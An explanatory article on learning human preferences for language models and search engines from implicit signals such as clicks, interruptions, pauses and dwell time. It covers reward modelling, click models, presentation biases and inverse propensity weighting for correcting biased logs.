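# Learning human preferences from interruptions, pauses, tone of voice and clicks, and the biases in these signals

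## What are implicit interaction signals, and how could a model learn from them?

People constantly react to search engines, chatbots and voice assistants without being asked to. They click one result and skip another, copy a paragraph, rephrase a question, or start talking before the assistant has finished. Search engines and recommender systems have learned from such reactions for more than two decades. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and newer voice assistants, would like to train their models on them too. Whether that works depends on how much a reaction reveals about what the person wanted.

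Suppose a user asks a voice assistant how long to boil an egg. The assistant says it depends on the egg's size, mentions six minutes for a soft yolk, and is moving on to hard yolks when the user says "okay" and the assistant stops talking. The user may have heard the number they needed, found the answer too long, or wanted to add that it was a duck egg. They may have been talking to a child in the kitchen. Or they may only have been showing that they were listening, in which case the assistant had no reason to stop. A training process that counted every cut-off answer as bad could penalize the assistant for giving the number quickly.

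### Sorting the signals

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a rating, a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is behaviour that serves the user's own purposes, from which someone else infers a judgement. A good way to classify this behaviour is by purpose. Oard and Kim's *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior* groups what people do with documents into examining them, retaining them, referring to them elsewhere and annotating them. Kelly and Teevan's *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference* adds creating something new. In conversation, people also have purposes that don't arise with documents, such as clearing up a misunderstanding or getting a turn to speak.

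| What the user is doing | Signal | Tempting reading | Another cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and reading | Click, dwell time (how long an item stays open), gaze, mouse movement | Interest | A catchy title, a high place on the page, a phone call with the page left open |
| Using the answer elsewhere | Copy | The answer was useful | Quoting a mistake to a colleague |
| Making the answer fit | Edit | The edited version is better | The draft was good enough to be worth editing |
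| Repairing a misunderstanding | Rephrased request | The first answer missed | The user changed their mind |
| Taking the turn | Barge-in | The answer was bad | The answer had already done its job |
| Leaving the turn open | Pause | Doubt, or assent | Thinking, or a slow connection |
| Speaking at all | Prosody | Pleasure or annoyance | Tiredness, or a habit of speech |

In speech research, a barge-in is when a user starts speaking while a voice system is still speaking. Prosody is how something is said, including pitch, loudness, rhythm and duration, rather than the words themselves. A backchannel is a short sound or word, such as "mm-hmm", that people use to show they are listening without trying to take the turn. It is easy to mistake for a barge-in. This mistake matters more with full-duplex models, which are voice models that listen and speak at the same time, because overlapping speech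 is a normal part of conversations with them.

The same preference can produce opposite signals, depending on what the person is trying to do. Oard and Kim describe an experiment in which every journal article that readers printed turned out to be relevant, though the readers had spent little time on many of them. Presumably they meant to read the paper copy. A system that relied on dwell time alone would have underrated those articles. Dwell time is still informative. In a six-week study that Kelly and Teevan describe, eight people read and rated some 8,000 newsgroup articles, and spent longer on the ones they found interesting. The best cut-off, 20 seconds, identified 30% of the interesting articles, and 70% of the articles it selected were interesting. Saving and copying were unrelated to interest in that study, though they look like much stronger endorsements.

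### How a preference becomes training

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe as two stages, reward modelling and then policy optimisation. With the collection of data in front, the steps are these:

1. Developers collect preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same context, one marked as better than the other.
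2. They train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number predicting how much people would like that response. Training adjusts it until the preferred response in each pair tends to get the higher number.
3. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started.

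Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, a method for learning from dissatisfied users, give the loss for a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$. Writing its constant as $\kappa$, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\kappa \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \kappa \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

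averaged over all pairs. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen reference copy, $\kappa$ sets how strongly the pairs count, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model raises the preferred response, relative to the reference copy, above the rejected one. Pairs that the model already separates by a wide margin contribute little to the next update, and pairs it has the wrong way round contribute most. That is sensible when the labels are right. When a label is wrong, the pair pulls hardest on a model that had the order right.

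Implicit signals enter at the first step. A copied answer can serve as a positive example for the reward model. A rephrased request can supply a pair: the answer that prompted the rephrasing is the rejected response, and the answer that finally satisfied the user is the preferred one. *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) applied similar logic at Amazon Alexa, where interruptions helped to show what needed fixing and successful rephrasings showed how to fix it. Such complete pairs are rare in chat logs. *DRIFT* found only 491 conversations among 88,920 in which a user moved from dissatisfaction to satisfaction after a revised answer. For the rest of the training, it kept the answer that had displeased the user as the rejected response and paired it with a new answer from the model, which was assumed to be better.

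### Why developers want these signals

Few users rate a model's answers. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) puts the share who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at 1 to 3%. That figure is weakly sourced, since it comes from a sentence in *DRIFT* whose only citation is a company's blog post from May 2024. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) gives stronger evidence, based on nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's own developers use. The 372 developers in the sample rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Counted by conversation, the share was 2%. The 1 to 3% figure therefore seems to be the right order of magnitude, at least for people busy with work.

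Rating takes time and requires a small decision, as Oard and Kim noted of earlier search systems, and the benefit to the person rating is hard to see. The people who do rate are also an unrepresentative sample. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which uses thumbs ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, cautions that raters select themselves and may do so mostly when an answer was notably good or bad.

Implicit signals are more plentiful than explicit ratings. When Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the sentiment of each follow-up prompt, it found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the rate at which users left ratings. But these signals have a selection problem too. They mostly express dissatisfaction, with about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive. A third of the conversations had only one user turn, so they contained no follow-up to judge. *The Era of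 Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) puts positive feedback at 1.25% of user messages and explains that satisfied users often just leave.

There is some direct evidence that behaviour carries information the text of an answer lacks. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of paid online workers reading pairs of chatbot answers. Reward models given only the text picked the preferred answer about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. A classifier that also used mouse and gaze data reached 64%. That figure is probably too high, because the team chose the 50 most useful features on the whole dataset before splitting it for testing. With all features kept, accuracy was 61%, still higher than that of the text-only models.

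### From behaviour back to preference

To get from a barge-in to a preference, one needs an account of how preferences produce barge-ins. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a general one. They were writing about robots, and their idea was to treat any human reaction as a choice from a set of options, including options nobody spelled out. In its simpler form the formula reads

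$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}$$

where:

- $C$ is the set of options open to the person, and $c^*$ is the one they took;
- $\psi$, the grounding function, translates each option into the course of events it leads to;
- $r$ is the reward, a number for how much the person values a course of events, and it is what the learner wants to find out;
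- $\beta$ says how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero they choose at random, and as it grows they almost never choose anything but the best.

The probability of a choice rises with the exponential of its reward, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. To infer the reward from a choice, a learner starts with some belief about $r$, observes $c^*$, and shifts its belief towards rewards that would have made $c^*$ likely. An ordinary preference pair is the case in which $C$ contains two responses and the person sees both.

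An interruption fits the pattern that Jeon and colleagues work out for switching off a robot. The options are to stop the answer or to listen on. Stopping leads to the answer as far as it got, followed by silence; listening on leads to the whole answer. With two options the formula shrinks to

$$P(\text{stop}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_{\text{cut}} - r_{\text{full}})\big)$$

If the cut version is worth 2 units more to the user than the full one, a user with $\beta = 1$ interrupts 88% of the time and a user with $\beta = 0.1$ only 55% of the time. The interruption is evidence that the user prefers the answer that ends at "six minutes" to the same answer carried on to hard yolks. It isn't evidence about the quality of the first half, which may have been excellent, so the formula doesn't justify lowering the score of the whole answer.

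Even the modest conclusion depends on having the right set of options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that an implicit set is risky because nobody observes it. The parent talking to a child, for example, was not choosing between stopping the answer and hearing it out. Silence can be just as misleading, because someone who has left the room does not interrupt and looks like a contented listener in the log. In that case examination is missing, meaning that the user did not see or hear the item.

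Copies raise the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues write a copy as a product, $Y = Y^* \cdot T$, where $Y^*$ is 1 if the user liked the answer and $T$ is 1 if they were disposed to act on their opinion. A user who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it, or may have found it helpful but had no use for a copy. People copy factual answers but seldom copy small talk, even when they enjoy it. Propensity is the probability that an existing preference gets the chance to appear in the log, and it differs between kinds of answer.

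The formalism can combine several weak signals by multiplying their probabilities, but this is valid only if the signals are independent once the reward is known. A barge-in and a raised voice may both come from the user having a bad morning, and multiplying their probabilities would then count that single cause twice.

### What behaviour alone cannot settle

The formula assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what happens without an assumption of this kind. They split a person into a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any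 reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces $\pi$ no matter what reward function it receives.

Suppose a user cuts off every spoken answer after ten seconds. They may dislike long answers and act on that preference, have no preference and interrupt out of habit, or love long answers and always do the opposite of what they want. All three explanations predict the same log. More data will not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. The user's preference is therefore not identifiable. In work on logged feedback, identifiability means that the data could, at least in unlimited quantity, separate preference from propensity.

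Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the contrarian. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this approach, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra instructions, so the contrarian is about as simple as the sensible account. The creature of habit with no preferences is probably simpler still, since describing it takes little more than describing the behaviour. Their argument that the sensible account must be more complicated is qualitative, and they label it a conjecture, but the result about the contrarian does not depend on it.

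Ruling out the contrarian requires an assumption from outside the data, called a normative assumption. The choice formula makes one by setting $\beta$ above zero, which assumes that people tend to choose what they like. This is reasonable, but it leaves gaps. Only the product of $\beta$ and $r$ appears in the formula, so doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves its predictions unchanged. The learner therefore can't distinguish a decisive user with a mild dislike from an erratic user with a strong one. The formula also treats mistakes as random, but many are systematic. Someone who interrupts every person and machine they talk to will mislead the learner in the same direction every time.

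People still infer each other's wishes, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to mean that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Having people check an automatic label relies on those assumptions. In the Google study, two of the researchers read samples of developers' prompts in context and labelled them by hand. They agreed substantially, and the automatic sentiment label matched their final label 75% of the time. The comparison with the developers' own thumbs ratings was much smaller, because only 32 turns had both a rating and a prompt that was not neutral in tone.

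## What did search engines find out about what a click means?

Search logs have one advantage over recordings of people talking to a voice assistant, which is that they can show what else the user could have chosen. For each query, a search engine can store the results it displayed along with the ones the user opened. Early attempts to learn from clicks often ignored the rest of the list and counted each click as a vote for the page.

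### From votes to comparisons

Joachims (2002), in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, showed the problem with treating clicks as votes for relevance, using data from LASER, a search engine for the web pages of Carnegie Mellon's computer science school. If clicks marked relevant pages, people would click nearer the top of a better ranking. Human judges found large differences in quality between three versions of LASER, but the average rank of the clicked results was 6.26, 6.18 and 6.04, and the margins of error were far wider than the gaps. Joachims's explanation is that people scan the first ten or so links and open the most promising ones, however good or bad those are. A much better page further down gets no clicks because nobody scrolls to it.

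A click does support a comparison, though. In Joachims's example, a user searches for "support vector machine" and opens results 1, 3 and 7. If the user read from top to bottom, they saw result 2 and passed over it before opening result 3, so they probably thought 3 looked better. By the same reasoning, 7 looked better than 2, 4, 5 and 6. The click on result 1 yields no comparison, because there was nothing above it to skip. Results 8 to 10 yield none either, since the user may never have reached them. If $K$ is the set of clicked ranks, the rule is

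$$\text{result } i \succ \text{result } j \quad \text{whenever } j < i,\; i \in K,\; j \notin K$$

The output is a set of preference pairs, the same kind of data that reward models now learn from. Joachims used them to train a ranking function that scores a page $d$ for a query $q$ as $w \cdot \Phi(q,d)$. Here $\Phi$ is a list of features, such as how well the query matches the page's title and whether Google put the page in its top ten, and $w$ holds the weight of each feature. For every pair, training asks that

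$$w \cdot \Phi(q,d_i) \;\geq\; w \cdot \Phi(q,d_j) + 1 - \xi_{ij}, \qquad \xi_{ij} \geq 0$$

The preferred page should score at least 1 higher than the skipped one, and $\xi_{ij}$ measures how far a pair falls short. The algorithm, called the Ranking SVM, searches for small weights that keep the total shortfall low.

To test it, Joachims built Striver, which pooled results from Google and four other search engines. About 20 researchers and students in Dortmund used it in the autumn of 2001, and 260 of their queries with clicks became training data. Striver then merged the learned ranking with Google's into a single list. At any point in the list, a reader had seen about as many top links from one ranking as from the other, so neither could gain from a better position. Users clicked more of the learned ranking's links on 29 queries and more of Google's on 13. Another 46 queries had a tie or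 no click.

The learned function beat Google partly because it could use all five engines' rankings of a page. It also beat a fairer baseline, a simple merger of the five rankings with no learning, by 21 queries to 9. The users were a small group with similar interests, and the function learned to favour CiteSeer, a site for scientific papers.

The skip-above rule is also biased. Chapelle and Zhang (2009) point out in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking* that every pair it produces puts a lower-ranked result above a higher-ranked one, so a learner given only these pairs tends to reverse the engine's order. To counter this, Joachims had added 50 artificial constraints for each clicked page, which placed it above pages drawn at random from the candidates. These constraints kept the learned ranking fairly close to the original rankings.

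### Where people looked before they clicked

The rule assumes that people read down the list and consider what they skip. Joachims, Granka and colleagues tested this with an eye tracker in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005). They asked 34 Cornell undergraduates to answer ten questions using Google and obtained full eye recordings for 29 of them. Half the questions asked for a particular page, such as the homepage of the statistician Michael Jordan, and half for a fact, such as where New York's tallest mountain is. Five judges later ranked the shuffled result summaries by how promising they looked. When two judges each had a preference between two summaries, they preferred the same one 89.5% of the time.

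The students read the results roughly from top to bottom but skipped some. Before clicking the third result, they had looked at the second in 83% of cases and at the first in 74%. About half the time, they had also looked at the result just below the one they clicked. Attention dropped after the sixth or seventh result, where they had to scroll. The top two results drew almost equal attention, but the first got far more clicks.

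In a second phase, the team altered Google's results before the students saw them. Of the 16 students with usable eye recordings, six saw the normal list, five saw it with the top two results swapped, and five saw it in reverse order. None of them suspected anything. Those with reversed lists looked at more results, and the average rank of their clicks was 4.03 instead of 2.66. They also clicked less, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80. So people respond to relevance, but they don't fully make up for a bad ranking. Among clicks in the top five places, the clicked result's average position in the judges' relevance ranking was 2.67 when the list was normal or swapped, and 3.27 when it was reversed. People settle for less relevant results when the alternatives are worse, which Joachims and colleagues call quality bias.

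The team then tested several ways of turning clicks into preference pairs. The table shows the percentage of each method's pairs that matched the judges' preferences. Guessing would score 50%.

| Rule | First phase, summaries | Second phase, summaries | Second phase, full pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clicked result beats every skipped result above it | 80.8 | 83.1 | 78.2 |
| The last clicked result beats every skipped result above it | 83.1 | 83.8 | 80.9 |
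| A clicked result beats a skipped result directly above it | 82.3 | 81.6 | 80.7 |
| A clicked result beats an unclicked result directly below it | 84.1 | 70.4 | 67.4 |
| A later click beats an earlier click | 67.2 | 46.9 | 64.3 |
| *Agreement between two judges* | *89.5* | *82.5* | *86.4* |

Skip-above pairs were nearly as reliable as a second human judge, and they still scored 83.0% when the list was reversed. Comparing a click with the result below it scored highest in the first phase, but that score was inflated because Google usually puts the better page first. Even someone who blindly clicked the top link every time would score 62.4%. When the list was reversed, the score for comparing a click with the result below it fell to 70.0%.

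The results come from a few dozen students at one university, with only five people in the reversed condition. The percentages also leave out pairs that the judges considered equal. Still, the journal version of the study, *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations* (2007), reports that preferences inferred from clicks are also reasonably accurate between results from successive rewordings of the same query.

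### Two models of what goes unclicked

Comparisons avoid the question of how good a page is on its own. To estimate that from clicks, researchers needed an explicit account of why people leave results unopened. In the examination model, a click requires two things: the user looks at the result, and what they see appeals to them. For a result $u$ in position $p$,

$$P(\text{click} \mid u, p) = \alpha_u \, \beta_p$$

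where $\beta_p$ is the probability that the user examines position $p$, and $\alpha_u$ is the probability that they click once they have looked. The model treats examination as a matter of position alone.

Suppose every user looks at the first search result and 30% look at the fifth. A result that half of its viewers click gets clicks from 50% of users when it is ranked first and 15% when it is ranked fifth. In the raw counts, the fifth-ranked result would look worse than a first-ranked result that only 20% of viewers click. Dividing 15% by 0.3 recovers the 50%, and inverse propensity scoring uses the same idea to correct click logs.

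The hard part is estimating $\beta_p$. Chapelle and Zhang explain that average click rates by position can't be used for this, because search engines put their best results at the top. A low click rate in fifth place reflects both less attention and worse pages, and log data can separate the two only if the same result appears in different positions.

The examination model also ignores the neighbours. In the cascade model, users go down the list one result at a time, click the first one that seems relevant, and stop. If $r_i$ is the probability that the result in position $i$ seems relevant, then

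$$P(\text{click on } i) = r_i \prod_{j=1}^{i-1} (1 - r_j)$$

The product is the probability that the user rejected every result above this one. A third-place result with $r = 0.5$ gets clicks in about 40% of searches when the two results above it are poor ($r = 0.1$ each), but in only 2% when they are good ($r = 0.8$ each). The examination model would predict the same click rate in both cases.

*An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (Craswell, Taylor and colleagues, 2008) tested these ideas by making small changes to a major search engine's rankings and measuring how clicks changed. It compared four hypotheses and a logistic regression. Two simple hypotheses fitted the data poorly. One was that some users click the top result whatever it is, and the other was that attention just fades down the page. The cascade model best explained clicks at the early ranks.

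The model can't be literally true, however. The Cornell students often glanced below a result before clicking it, and sometimes didn't look at every result above it. The model also allows only one click per search, which leaves out anyone who opens a page, finds it useless and comes back to try another.

Chapelle and Zhang relaxed that restriction by separating attraction from satisfaction. In their model, a summary attracts the user with probability $a_u$. Once the user has opened the page, it satisfies them with probability $s_u$, and they stop. Otherwise they go on to the next result with probability $\gamma$ or give up. The relevance of the page is then

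$$r_u = a_u s_u$$

Suppose one page has a catchy title ($a = 0.6$) but thin content ($s = 0.2$), and another has a dull title ($a = 0.3$) but solid content ($s = 0.8$). Multiplying the two values gives 0.12 for the first page and 0.24 for the second, so the second ranks higher, although the first would have the higher click rate.

Chapelle and Zhang tested the model on 58 million sessions from a commercial search engine. They hid the sessions in which a page appeared first and predicted its click rate in that position from sessions in which it appeared lower down. Their model beat the examination, cascade and logistic models, and worked best with $\gamma = 0.9$, meaning that an unsatisfied user nearly always kept looking. But this test checks only attraction. They acknowledge that satisfaction is much harder to verify, because the log records only that a person stopped clicking.

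### Position, trust and attractive wording

Presentation bias occurs when the way results are displayed affects how users react to them. It has several causes, and fixing one can leave the others in place.

Position bias is the tendency of results in some places, usually the top, to draw more clicks regardless of quality. Researchers can detect it by moving a result and checking whether its click rate changes, as Craswell and colleagues did. A change shows that position matters, but not why. People may never look at the lower results, or they may look and still prefer whatever the engine put first.

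That second possibility is trust bias, the tendency to click a highly ranked result because the system ranked it highly. Joachims and colleagues looked for it in the top two results, which the students viewed about equally often. If position made no difference once people had looked, the better result should get the click equally often in either place. With the normal list, when the judges preferred the first result, it got 19 of the 20 clicks that went to only one of the two. When they preferred the second, it got only 2 of 7. With the two results swapped, the one shown first still got 10 of 17 such clicks when the judges preferred the other. When they rated the two as equal, the one shown first got 20 of 24 across the normal and swapped lists.

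The counts are small. In the first phase of the study, students who clicked the first result had looked at the second beforehand in only 57% of cases, so many of them may never have compared the two. They may have skipped the comparison because they trusted Google, or because they just took the first result that seemed good enough, and the click counts fit both explanations.

A system that learns from clicks can correct for how often people see each result by giving extra weight to results that few people see, but this correction still treats every click as a sign of relevance. In *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, Agarwal, Wang and colleagues drop that assumption and explicitly model mistaken clicks.

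Attractive wording can get a result more clicks even when its position stays the same. *Beyond Position Bias* (Yue, Roehrig and Patel, 2010) studied this at Google through the bold type that search engines use to highlight words in a result, and found a bias towards results with more attractive titles. According to a 2010 blog post, *Google on presentation bias in search*, the researchers ran A/B tests, which give different users different versions, to see how bold words in titles and abstracts changed click rates. Bold type doesn't change the page behind the link, so extra clicks that come from the highlighting alone are not evidence about that page.

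The meaning of words can have a similar effect. *Captions and Biases in Diagnostic Search* found that people were significantly more likely to look at and click summaries containing alarming medical phrases such as "heart attack", whatever their rank. These clicks are harder to dismiss as bias, because someone searching for the cause of chest pain may really want to rule out a heart attack, and the click then reflects a worry missing from the query. But a search engine that learned from such clicks without allowing for the wording could show frightening pages to people with harmless symptoms.

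### Time spent after the click

Users decide to click after reading a summary, before they have seen the page, so what they do next might reveal a misleading title. If most people who open a page return to the results within seconds, the page probably didn't contain what its title suggested. The Cornell study gives a hint of this. The rule that users prefer a result they click later to one they clicked earlier agreed with judgements of the summaries 47% of the time, and with judgements of the full pages 64% of the time. The difference is not statistically significant, but it would be expected if people came back from disappointing pages and tried another.

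Joachims and colleagues review studies that disagree on whether dwell time, the time a person spends on a page after clicking, shows that the page was useful. Claypool and colleagues found that reading time and scrolling predicted relevance in web browsing, which fits the newsgroup study, where people spent longer on articles that interested them. In search tasks, however, Kelly and Belkin found that reading time did not indicate relevance, because it varied so much between people and between tasks. Fox and colleagues found a link between time and satisfaction, but they measured the total time a person spent with the search engine rather than the time on one page.

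The type of task probably explains much of the disagreement. People reading the news for pleasure stay with an article because they like it. Someone checking a museum's opening hours may need five seconds on a good page and a minute on a bad one. A fixed cut-off for time on a page that filters out misleading headlines would also count the best answer as a failure. A sensible cut-off would have to depend on the task and the person's usual reading speed, and a click log records neither directly.

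### When the answer is on the results page

A relevant search result sometimes gets no click because its snippet has already answered the question. *Advancing Neural Click Models for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Hager, 2026) lists this among the known distortions of click data. Google's AI Overviews, introduced in 2024, make it much more common by placing AI-generated answers above the other results. Google says they reach more than 2 billion people, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026).

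Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, measured the effect of AI Overviews on clicks. The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 consenting US adults in March 2025, including 91,121 visits to Google result pages. About 18% of searches produced an AI Overview.

| What the user did next | With an AI Overview | Without one |
|---|---|---|
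| Clicked a search result | 8% of visits | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the AI Overview | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The differences remained after the team allowed for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits. They are still correlations, since AI Overviews appear more often for certain kinds of questions, which may need fewer clicks anyway. The team also collected the result pages on 10 and 11 April, after the browsing took place, so some people may have seen a different page from the one in the data.

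The end of a session is not reliable evidence of success, because the log can look the same whether the person found the right answer, believed a wrong one or gave up. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), people answered yes-or-no health questions with the help of ten ordinary links, an AI Overview or a chat assistant. Participants were less often right when the AI Overview contained an incorrect answer. Few people opened any pages, which the researchers attribute mostly to the questions, since a snippet is often enough for a yes or no.

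We also can't assume that people read everything in a generated summary. Frommholz (2026), in *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, gave 30 people a search engine for social science literature, with and without AI summaries. They rarely expanded the summaries to see the full text. When summaries were available, they also clicked slightly fewer results and reworded slightly fewer queries, but these differences could be due to chance because the group was so small.

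Eye tracking can fill some of the gap, as it did for ordinary results. *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) examined in the lab whether people scroll past AI-generated results to reach the links below. Airgentic's *Search behaviour may not be changing as much as we think*, a company blog post about the study, reports that attention is still concentrated in the top left of the page. If so, position bias remains, but an AI-generated answer now occupies the favored position.

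To study larger numbers of people, researchers have to rely on cursor movements and scrolling. *846,000 Google Searches Reveal How AI Overviews Are Changing User Behavior* (Van Buskirk, 2026) analysed US search sessions from February and March 2026 and found that people scrolled back up the page nearly twice as often when there was an AI Overview. They may have been checking the overview against the links, or returning to it because the links didn't help.

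## How can click logs be corrected, and when does the correction fail?

Search engines can correct their click logs by giving more weight to clicks in places that few people look at. Pollsters do the same when they find, as they often do, that young people rarely answer the phone. They count each one who does as several people.

### Weighting each click

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, worked this idea out for rankings. They start from the ideal case, in which the engine knows which results the person searching would find relevant. Let $r(d)$ be 1 if result $d$ is relevant to that person and 0 if it isn't. A good ranking $y$ puts the relevant results near the top, so one measure of its quality is the sum of their ranks:

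$$\Delta(y) = \sum_{d} \text{rank}(d \mid y)\; r(d)$$

Lower is better. If the relevant results are in first and fourth place, the sum is 5.

A click log reveals only some of the values of $r$. Let $o(d)$ be 1 if the user examined the result, and let $p(d)$ be the probability of that, which is the propensity. Assume for now that people click exactly those results that they examine and find relevant, so that a click is $c(d) = o(d)\,r(d)$. The inverse propensity scoring (IPS) estimate is then

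$$\hat\Delta(y) = \sum_{d} \frac{c(d)}{p(d)}\; \text{rank}(d \mid y)$$

The propensity depends on the result's position in the old ranking, which the user saw, while the rank is its position in the new ranking $y$. An engine can therefore use a log from one ranking to evaluate another that no user has seen.

To see why the estimate is right on average, imagine the same person repeating the same search many times and looking further down the list on some occasions than on others. What they find relevant stays the same. Only $o(d)$ changes, and its average is $p(d)$, so

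$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\Delta(y)\big] = \sum_d \frac{\mathbb{E}[o(d)]\, r(d)}{p(d)}\,\text{rank}(d \mid y) = \sum_d \frac{p(d)\, r(d)}{p(d)}\,\text{rank}(d \mid y) = \Delta(y)$$

The propensities cancel only if the propensity in the denominator is the true one and is above zero for every relevant result. If nobody ever looks at the fiftieth result, it gets no clicks, so there is nothing to weight. Unclicked results drop out of the sum, so the correction doesn't require knowing whether the user saw them.

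Here is an invented example. An engine shows results A and B 1,000 times each.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a user finds it relevant | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Probability that a user examines it | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Clicks | 360 | 180 |
| Clicks divided by the correct propensity | 400 | 600 |
| The same, with B's propensity wrongly set to 0.6 | 400 | 300 |

The raw clicks favour A by two to one. Weighting changes the totals to 400 for A and 600 for B, the clicks each would have received if everyone had looked at both. If the engine sets B's propensity to 0.6, B's total drops to 300 and A wrongly ranks first again. B ranks first only if the engine estimates its propensity at below 0.45. An estimate that is too low inflates B's total. At 0.1, B's clicks would count as 1,800, more than B could have received.

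To train a ranker this way, Joachims and colleagues added the weights to the Ranking SVM, the algorithm behind Striver. For each click $j$, training now compares the clicked result with every other candidate $d$ for that query. With $\xi_{jd}$ again measuring how far a pair falls short, the algorithm minimises

$$\frac{\lVert w \rVert^2}{2} + \frac{C}{n} \sum_{j} \sum_{d} \frac{\xi_{jd}}{p_j}$$

where $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared feature weights, $n$ is the number of clicks and $C$ sets how much the shortfalls matter. A click in a place that one user in ten examines counts ten times as much as a click in a place that everyone examines. Each click is its own training example, so the method can use queries that occur only once. Click models usually need many searches for the same query before they can estimate how relevant a page is.

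*Non-Clicks Mean Irrelevant?* (2020) argues that inverse propensity scoring (IPS) leaves a bias in these comparisons because it reweights the clicked result but not the unclicked results that training pushes below it. Some of those unclicked results are relevant, but users didn't see them. The paper proposes weighting each pair of clicked and unclicked results instead of the click.

### Simulated searchers and real ones

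Joachims and colleagues first tested the method on simulated clicks. They used a Yahoo collection in which people had rated pages for each query, and treated the two highest ratings as relevant. They used a ranker trained on 1% of the ratings as the old search engine. The simulated users examined the result at rank $k$ with probability $1/k$. They clicked every relevant result they examined and 10% of the irrelevant ones, so about a third of all clicks were on irrelevant results.

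As the log grew, the weighted method approached the performance of a Ranking SVM trained on all the ratings. The same algorithm without the weights hardly improved with more clicks. More data averages out random error but not position bias, which skews every batch of clicks in the same direction. On small logs, the unweighted method did better because weighting makes the estimate noisier.

The mistaken clicks did surprisingly little harm. Suppose people click relevant results with probability $\epsilon_+$ and irrelevant ones with probability $\epsilon_-$ once they have looked, wherever the result stands. The weighted clicks on a result then average

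$$\epsilon_- + (\epsilon_+ - \epsilon_-)\, r(d)$$

The noise adds the same constant to every result and shrinks all differences by the same factor, so the best ranking doesn't change. In an experiment, the weighted method's lead over the unweighted one grew as the noise rose until 59.8% of clicks fell on irrelevant results.

The team also tested the method with deliberately wrong propensities. It still beat the uncorrected method when small propensities were overestimated. Underestimating them could do real damage, because it further increases the weights of clicks that already count the most.

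Simulated users behave exactly as the method assumes, so a test with real users matters more. The team trained on 21 days of clicks, about 7,200, from a search engine for scientific articles. They then compared rankers by showing users merged lists of their results, as Joachims had done with Striver. The weighted ranker beat the engine's hand-tuned one on 87 queries, lost on 48 and tied on 83. Against a ranker trained on the same clicks without weights, it won on 95, lost on 60 and tied on 102. These margins are unlikely to be due to chance. Users clicked more on the weighted ranker's results, but this doesn't establish that experts would judge those results more relevant.

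### Measuring how often people look

The engine in the live test got its propensities from random swaps. For seven days, before showing a list, it exchanged the top result with the result at a randomly chosen rank from 1 to 21. If $a$ is the probability that users click these top results once they have looked, the click rate is $p_1 a$ when the results stay in first place and $p_k a$ when they move to rank $k$. Dividing one by the other removes $a$:

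$$\frac{\text{click rate at rank } k}{\text{click rate at rank } 1} = \frac{p_k\, a}{p_1\, a} = \frac{p_k}{p_1}$$

If top results get clicks in 40% of searches when shown first and in 12% when moved to fifth, people look at fifth place 30% as often as first place. The correction needs only these ratios, because doubling every propensity (the chance that someone looks at a given place) halves all the estimates without changing their order. In the live test, the smallest propensity was about 0.12.

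Moving the best result to twentieth place gives some users a visibly worse page. Radlinski and Joachims (2006) used a gentler swap that exchanges only neighbouring results, with either order equally likely. Each result in a pair is on top half the time, so position favours neither, and the clicks show which one users prefer without any estimate of propensity. Neighbour swaps can also measure propensities, by comparing second place with first, third with second and so on, and multiplying the ratios. This multiplies the errors too, so if each of nine ratios is 5% too high, the estimate for tenth place is 55% too high.

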